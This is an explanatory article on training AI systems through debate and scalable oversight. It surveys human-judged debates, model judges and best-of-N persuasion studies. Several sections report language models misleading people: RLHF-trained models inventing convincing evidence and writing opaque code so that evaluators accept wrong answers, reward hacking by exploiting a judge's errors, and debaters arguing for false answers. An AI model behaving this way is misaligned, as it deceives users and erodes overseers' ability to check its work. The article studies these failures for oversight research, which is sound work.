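# Training debaters and provers: from human-judged debates to models optimized to convince a weaker judge

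## What it means to train a model to debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The judge decides who won, and the model is trained using that verdict as the reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger system.

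Such methods address a problem with how developers already train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, but when they can't, training favours whatever looks good to them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model against an opponent. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent maximizes its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The two agents can share the same weights, and the model improves through self-play, playing against copies of itself as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched and makes the task harder as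 the model gets better.

In this game, the agents choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. Many later experiments instead told each debater which answer to defend, so one debater in every game had to argue for something false. In another common version, which is asymmetric, one player proposes an answer and a second player, the critic, attacks it.

Training requires more debates than people can judge, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model could be weaker than the debaters.

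### A training method that many people read as something else

After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate. Irving and colleagues write that at test time "we do not need to run the debate". They focus on training because the incentives of a finished system are hard to repair. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". A training signal is the reward or preference label that an algorithm uses to update a model's weights.

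Many readers instead picture a user with a hard question who reads two models' arguments about it and then decides. The name "debate" suggests this, as does some of the literature. For example, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 proposal as "a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems".

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, and the liar had to declare a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Both players were search procedures with full access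 to the judge, not models trained to debate.

Even after capable language models became available, most researchers kept testing debates between models they had not trained to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran such tests on nine tasks with about five million model calls, and acknowledged that the results were not direct evidence about debate as a training protocol. In a separate literature, "debate" means that a group of models discusses a problem and votes on it, with no judge and no reward.

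The two uses need different evidence. For debate to help a judge at the time of use, the judge has to do better with the transcript than without it. A training signal has to stay accurate through thousands of updates that favour anything the judge rewards, including its mistakes. A protocol could easily meet the first requirement and fail the second. Deployment also tends to differ from a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent present.

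### The argument, and where it can break

The proposal rests on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This claim depends on a chain of steps, each of which assumes something about the judge, the players or the training.

Training a model to debate starts with a judge who cannot check the answer. For example, a judge who asks where to go on vacation and is told "Alaska" cannot tell from that reply whether a better destination exists. The judge must at least be open to persuasion, because one who already holds a false belief may keep it whatever the opposing debater argues. Irving and colleagues list this belief bias first among their reasons to worry.

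The opponent then points to the weakest step. The opponent answers "Bali", and the first player objects that your passport will not arrive in time. The opponent replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument instead of exploring the whole tree. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw, and a copy of the same model may well miss the same flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. There may also be no single flaw to find, for instance when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence.

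Next, the judge checks the disputed step. Debate assumes the judge can do this, but the recent evidence is uneven. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Debate helped human judges, but results for model judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 went from about 85% accuracy to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Human judges can also be misled. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 responses.

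If the judge can check the step, the liar should lose, but the honest player won't necessarily win, because an opponent also gains from a false objection to a true answer. Irving and colleagues titled one section "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered but rejected rewarding both players for honest behaviour, since two players with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie.

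Finally, training has to turn these wins and losses into a model that prefers true answers. In theory, the players are honest at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, proves that under certain protocols the player with the correct answer can secure the larger expected payoff. But gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium or stay at it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies without practice, and then one of them starts lying again and wins.

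*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) extends the chain into a structured argument that a trained system is safe to deploy, but concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

### One question, with and without an opponent

A small example shows what the opponent contributes. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer is 60, because there are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both. The tempting wrong answer is 70, which counts those 10 numbers twice. The judge in this example can do simple division but has trouble with counting problems. The probabilities below are invented.

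In consultancy, the condition debate is usually compared with, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The model writes that 50 plus 20 makes 70. The explanation is short and both figures are right, so the judge gives the answer a probability of 0.80. On another attempt, the model answers 60 and explains why it subtracted ten. The judge finds this harder to follow and gives 60 a probability of 0.70. If the reward is the judge's probability, training pushes the model towards answering 70.

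A critic now argues against each answer. It objects to 70 because 10 is both even and a multiple of 5, so the sum counts it twice. The judge can check that, and its probability for 70 falls to 0.10. The critic has only a bad argument against 60, that 50 plus 20 is more than 60. The proposer replies by pointing to the number 10, and the judge's probability for 60 ends at 0.85.

| Proposed answer | Reward in consultancy | Proposer's reward in debate | Critic's reward in debate |
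|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 60 (right) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The correct answer now scores 0.75 higher than the wrong one, so training pushes towards it. This depends on the judge. If a loud but baseless attack on 60 could lower the judge's probability to 0.05, the wrong answer would again score higher.

The two debaters' rewards add up to one. Subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Experiments calculate the rewards in different ways. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's confidence directly as the reward, measured as the probability that the judge model assigned to each debater's name when it picked a winner. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in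 RLAIF*, asked the judge eight times and used each debater's share of the votes as its reward, so six votes out of eight gave one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25.

In the example, the consultant chose its own answer, a setup researchers call open consultancy. In the older version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is then right only half the time, so debate can beat this baseline without being very good. Kenton and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own comparison.

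### From a verdict to new weights

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a model judge supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate training with a model judge is RLAIF with an opponent added. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one. RLVR therefore works only on tasks with known answers, where debate isn't needed. Researchers still run it on these tasks because its results give an approximate ceiling for the judged methods.

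Full reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so many studies use methods that need less. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse without a separate reinforcement learning loop. In debate, a pair can be two speeches for the same side of the same question. Best-of-N does not change the model's weights. The researcher samples N outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, which shows roughly which outputs training would favour. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which uses best-of-N in this way, cautions that it cannot show whether a trick learned on one question carries over to others.

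A related method, the prover-verifier game, trains a prover to write solutions and a smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It aims to make solutions legible, meaning easy for a person or a weaker model to check. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when its solutions have to be checkable as well as correct.

### Four ways to keep score

Studies of debate report several measures that are easy to confuse. The win rate is how often the judge sides with a debater, and it measures persuasion. A model debating a copy of itself wins half the time in a symmetric game, so researchers often measure its win rate against earlier or later versions of the model. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Answer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is correct, whatever the judge decides.

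Agreement between verdict and truth is how well the verdict separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0 when the verdict carries no information. If the judge accepts *a* right and *b* wrong answers and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)(*c*+*d*)).

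Here is an invented training run, with 100 proposed answers at each stage:

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Win rate | Answer accuracy | Judge accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0.58 |
| Middle | 84 of 85 | 13 of 15 | 97% | 85% | 86% | 0.25 |
| Late | 70 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 98% | 70% | 72% | 0.22 |

By the middle of the run, the model is better at the task and judge accuracy has gone up. But the judge now catches a much smaller share of errors, rejecting 2 of 15 wrong answers compared with 30 of 40 at the start. Its accuracy rose only because the model gave fewer wrong answers. Late in the run, the win rate rises slightly while answer accuracy falls by 15 points. This is reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Training without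 a critic ended in the same pattern in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

Answer accuracy matters most for a training method because users will receive the answers. But a developer without an answer key sees only the win rate, which in this table looks best when further training is least advisable.

How to interpret the results also depends on how the experimenter made the judge weaker than the debaters. The experimenter can create an information gap, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, or an ability gap, where the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters. In 2018, when models that reasoned better than people were not available, Irving and colleagues recommended the information gap as a substitute for the ability gap. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo and the debaters were built on the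 much smaller Llama 3 8B, so the judge's only handicap was that it could not read the story under discussion.

Debate can look good more easily when the judge cannot see the source text, because the debaters can help just by quoting the right passage. In 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, judges did better with debate than alone when the source article was hidden from them. On tasks where nothing was hidden, the advantage was small or absent.

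## Debates judged by people

Before anyone trained language models to debate, researchers had people write the arguments and other people judge them. A group at New York University ran the main series of these experiments, which began with two null results in 2022 and produced a positive one in 2023. The experiments test whether a judge who cannot check an answer gets closer to the truth by reading both sides, an early assumption in the argument for debate. If reading both sides doesn't help, using the judge's verdict to reward debaters gains little over asking the judge directly.

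### Reading questions against the clock

The New York studies took their questions from a single dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, most of them old science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question writer read the whole text before writing questions. Five people then tried each question with 45 seconds to skim or search the text, and three to five others tried it with no time limit. About half of the questions are in a "hard" subset, where most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer. On a sample of those, the majority vote of three untimed readers matched the official answer 89.1% of the time.

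Questions about a story suit debate research because the experimenter knows the right answers and can weaken the judge by restricting access to the text. The judge's disadvantage is a lack of information, since the questions are not especially difficult for someone who has read the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 professional writers to argue for one right and one wrong answer to each question about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned ten cents each time a judge picked a right answer they had argued for, and fifty cents each time a judge picked a wrong answer they had argued for. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also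 saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the quotations and arguments as well.

Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. In a pilot, giving judges 60 or 120 seconds instead of 90 made almost no difference. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

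In that experiment, neither writer had seen the other's argument, so neither rebutted the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain.

After the rebuttals, the judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the results in the two conditions were almost equal. None of the differences was statistically significant. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since two annotators who checked a sample gave the arguments an average of more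 than 7 out of 10.

### A longer debate over a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard questions from the same dataset but did not let the judge read the story. Two debaters who had read it each defended an assigned answer. They wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the interface highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Between turns, the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer.

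The judge also decided when to stop. Judges competed on a leaderboard for the highest average score, which the researchers defined as

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Certainty in the right answer scores 0 before the deduction, and a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities and makes long debates slightly costly. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

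Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In consultancy, a single expert argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but the judges were still human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
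|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. Accuracy in the human debates came fairly close to the ceiling, which the researchers estimated at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, where they would have scored better by giving both answers 50% at the start and stopping there.

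The ten-point gap is decent evidence from a small experiment. It is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent although the same people and stories recur. The group also introduced consultancy partway through data collection, when a somewhat different set of people was taking part.

The mistakes are informative too, although there were only about 25 in each human condition. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debate mistakes the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story. Judges themselves caused a third of the debate mistakes by stopping after a single round, or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the point that had persuaded them.

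### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found an effect where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always had to expect another reply, whereas the 2022 debates by Parrish and colleagues stopped after one rebuttal. Their judges could question the debaters and ask for evidence on a particular point. The judges also could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debate, whereas a judge with five minutes and the full text may learn more from skimming it than from the debaters' arguments.

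The comparison also changed, which makes the results less contradictory than they look. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help judges who already have the story and quotations from both sides. The 2023 study tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one who may be lying. It didn't test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, the condition in which the 2022 judges did best. Some of the 84% accuracy may therefore come from the quotations. The amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. But having quotations from both sides might, because a lying consultant chooses them for only one side.

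The positive result therefore holds when debaters have information the judge lacks, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where debaters are more capable than the judge. Obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate, had caused difficulties in earlier human debates about physics problems but caused few in these debates.

### Why GPT-4 debaters did not help

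Debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 because the model was weak in both roles. As a debater, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated how well debaters answered each other's arguments on a five-point scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.6 and people scored 2.5.

GPT-4 was bad at lying as a consultant, which made consultancy look safer than it is. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. They could spot its clumsy lies, but its unimpressive honest arguments left them in doubt. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may be partly responsible for its poor lying, and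 acknowledge that better prompts might have made it argue more skillfully.

"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" infers that as debaters become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. A training method needs this pattern, since training is supposed to make the debaters more skilled. But the trend rests on only two points, debating students differ from GPT-4 in much more than skill, and neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from the human ones. Stronger models have since done better as debaters before human judges, first in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues and then in 2026.

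### Training on approval with no opponent

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the language model is trained to score highly on it. Their consultants lied when instructed to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model becomes misleading without being told to, because it is rewarded for people's approval.

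They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs for competition-style problems. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on human ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated their evaluators, who had tried a couple of simple tests in a pilot. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

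People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and ten programming students had ten minutes per program. The last column of the table counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
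|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model trained on ratings of arguments, people chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. That reward model had the more relevant training data and produced the larger increase in errors.

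Wen and colleagues tested other explanations for the increase. It did not come from a few gullible evaluators, since between 71% and 90% of them got worse, depending on the task and reward. Reduced effort did not explain it either, since the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The fault therefore lies in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

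On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on reading it and relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

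The models had seven billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Its direction is still closely relevant to debate. The setup is a form of consultancy in which the consultant chose its own answer and was trained on something like a human verdict, and it learned to get people to accept wrong answers. The experiment shows what goes wrong when a model is rewarded for persuading people without an opponent, but it had no condition with a critic, so it can't show whether an opponent would have corrected the problem.

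### People and weaker models judging the same debates

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues compared human judges with model judges on debates between current systems, and hid no text from either. They chose ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair contains the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it funded exploratory research into them, then dropped the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

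The human judges in the study were 507 people from an online panel, not chosen for expertise. Each person picked a statement and gave a confidence level, read one debate or took part in one consultancy session, and then answered again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for instance that no supersonic aircraft had ever worked reliably. They could then count how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

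Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy group. A further 89 people read a debate and answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered beforehand, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

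The final scores alone are weak evidence that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and a simple two-proportion test of 57.6% against 48.8% with groups this small gives a p-value of about 0.25. The number of people who changed their answers is stronger evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched from true to false. After consultancy, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did, but didn't make them more accurate. This resembles what happened to the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

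Debate raised the accuracy of people who began with the wrong general belief from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below chance.

Model judges read debates from the same set. In the comparison below, the researchers gave the models no instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
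| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The last of these is a small open model. Two similar models also lost accuracy, though not significantly. Consultancy also lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Most of the models already had the facts, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues think this explains the contrast with Khan and colleagues, whose model judges could not see the story under discussion, started near chance and gained from debate. To leave more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told half of the model judges to hold the false general belief and the other half the true one. Accuracy then started near 50%. It rose by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but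 hardly changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the model both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to abandon that viewpoint if the debate gave good reason to. A model that kept its assigned false belief may have been following the first instruction.

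The study has other weaknesses. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, no subject expert checked them, and the questions test recall more than long chains of reasoning.

Even so, it creates a problem for experiments that replace a human judge with a weak model, as nearly all debate training does. On the same set of debates, one model judge gained more than five points and another lost more than six, so a training result may depend heavily on which judge the experimenter picked. Success or failure with a model judge is also weak evidence of how well debate would work with people, including how well they would judge the trained debater. Where debate lowers a judge's accuracy, as with Gemma, its verdict after a debate is a worse training signal than its unaided answer. An experimenter can check for this with little effort before training by testing the judge with and without debates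 on questions with known answers.

The results suggest that training a judge to imitate human verdicts matters, and that an off-the-shelf model is a poor substitute for a judge trained this way. They are not evidence against the judge that Irving and colleagues proposed, because none of the models here had learned to predict human verdicts.

### Panels of judges

A developer who distrusts a single judge could use several. Carro and colleagues tested this with people, partly by recombining answers they had already collected. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote in each. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy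 after a debate, when 74.0% of people who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% overall.

Discussing the debate in live chat groups did not improve people's accuracy, although they were more confident afterward. Accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Adding two language models to the conversation made no significant difference either.

Panels of models gained less from voting, and discussion could make them less accurate. A simple vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, but the gain was not significant. When the three had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give way to the majority. In panels that had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority.

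Seven-judge panels made up of different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model did not. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so either difference could explain the improvement. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain under any of the rules tested. Using more copies of the same judge to produce a training reward is therefore unlikely to remove the errors they share.

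### Too few verdicts to train on

People judge debates too slowly to supply the reward for debate training directly. Michael and colleagues needed almost a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, and collected 154 human debates. The 2026 comparison analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 decisions by models. Like Irving and colleagues, Michael and colleagues would therefore train a model judge on human verdicts. They add that people should keep judging new debates as the debaters improve, so that the debaters can't exploit an outdated judge.

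None of the debaters in these studies had been trained on judges' verdicts. The 2022 writers earned bonuses and the New York students competed on leaderboards, so they had reasons to persuade. The debate-team members had at least a year of competitive experience, but only months to practise against these judges. Claude Opus 4.5 was only prompted to argue. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy overstates how well they would do against a debater that had found them. Wen and colleagues trained a model until it could mislead people, but it faced no opponent, so none of these experiments had people judge a debate between two debaters trained to win.

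## Better arguments chosen by sampling, without training

Starting in 2024, researchers used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the most convincing of several sampled arguments, to test whether more persuasive arguments make judges more or less accurate. The first results were encouraging, but they came from debates about a text the judge couldn't read. In later experiments, where the judge had all the information, the gains were smaller and less reliable.

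### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden-story design of Michael and colleagues but used language models for all debaters and consultants. The questions came from QuALITY and were ones that all untimed readers had answered correctly but fewer than half of timed readers had. Each question had two options, the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

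A debate ran for three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, which kept the transcripts equal in length. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified ones.

The researchers made debaters more persuasive in two ways. In best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each version next to a placeholder reply in which the opponent insisted on being right. The version that made GPT-4-Turbo most confident in the debater's answer went into the debate. In critique-and-refine, which worked less well, a model that had read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, a scorer picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. The researchers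 combined these methods with four language models to produce 20 debaters of different strengths.

### From persuasive debaters to accurate judges

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues had different debaters play each other in a tournament on 291 questions. Each pair argued every question twice and swapped sides, so neither could benefit from getting the easier answers. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

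1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Plain Claude 2.1 was assigned a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 69% against plain Claude 2.1. Calculating these ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could raise them even on questions whose answers no one can check.

The researchers then used the right answers to give each debater two more ratings, one for when it argued for the right answer and one for when it argued for the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

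To measure judge accuracy separately, each debater played a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Both sides then have the same skill, so the judge's accuracy depends on the advantage of arguing for the truth. By the rating formula, if a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for right answers than for wrong ones, the judge should be right 64% of the time. A 200-point advantage gives 76%. As this reasoning predicts, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although neither was used to choose the arguments.

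The researchers concluded from this that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. The method did not guarantee that result. If best-of-N sampling had helped debaters arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, ratings would still have risen, but accuracy would have fallen. This happened in consultancy, where sampling more arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

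| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions. Michael and colleagues had suggested that their debates worked partly because the judge could ask questions, but in the new experiment, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Excluding verdicts in which the judge's confidence was below 75% left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

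In 67% of the remaining mistakes in debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In consultancy, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a lying consultant in 74% of the mistakes, a problem Michael and colleagues had also found with human experts.

### Doubts about the trend

Consultancy's decline follows partly from assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If the judge agrees with a fraction *c* of the consultants who are right and a fraction *w* of those who are wrong, then

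accuracy = 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2

As consultants become more persuasive, the judge's rates of agreement with right and wrong consultants both approach 100%, so its accuracy must approach 50%. Khan and colleagues included a point at 100% agreement and 50% accuracy when they fitted their trend line. The model judge's 54% accuracy means it agreed with right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. If the consultant could choose its own answer, a judge that agreed as often would be almost as accurate as the consultant.

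This objection weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy, especially for model judges. Human judges agreed with consultants arguing for the right answer 56 points more often than with those arguing for the wrong one, so debate's 10-point lead with human judges is better evidence than its 22-point lead with model judges. The objection doesn't affect the upward trend in debate, because a debater playing a copy of itself always wins half the time.

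The upward trend may largely reflect better quoting, since stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. In a separate test, model judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they also saw arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with people. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a program to verify quotations, a lying debater could invent a different story. Many questions have no source text that a program could check quotations against.

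Honesty training may have made GPT-4 a poor liar in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, and it may also have helped the truth to win here, since the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Such concessions make the judge look accurate, but they are weak evidence of how debate would work with a determined liar. The researchers adjusted their prompts to reduce concessions and used tempting wrong answers that a debater could partly support from the story.

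There is little evidence that the trend holds for human judges. People judged two weaker debaters, one rated 79 and the other −60. Both led to lower accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo, but their results were very similar despite the 139-point difference in ratings. The ratings came from model judges, and people may find different arguments persuasive.

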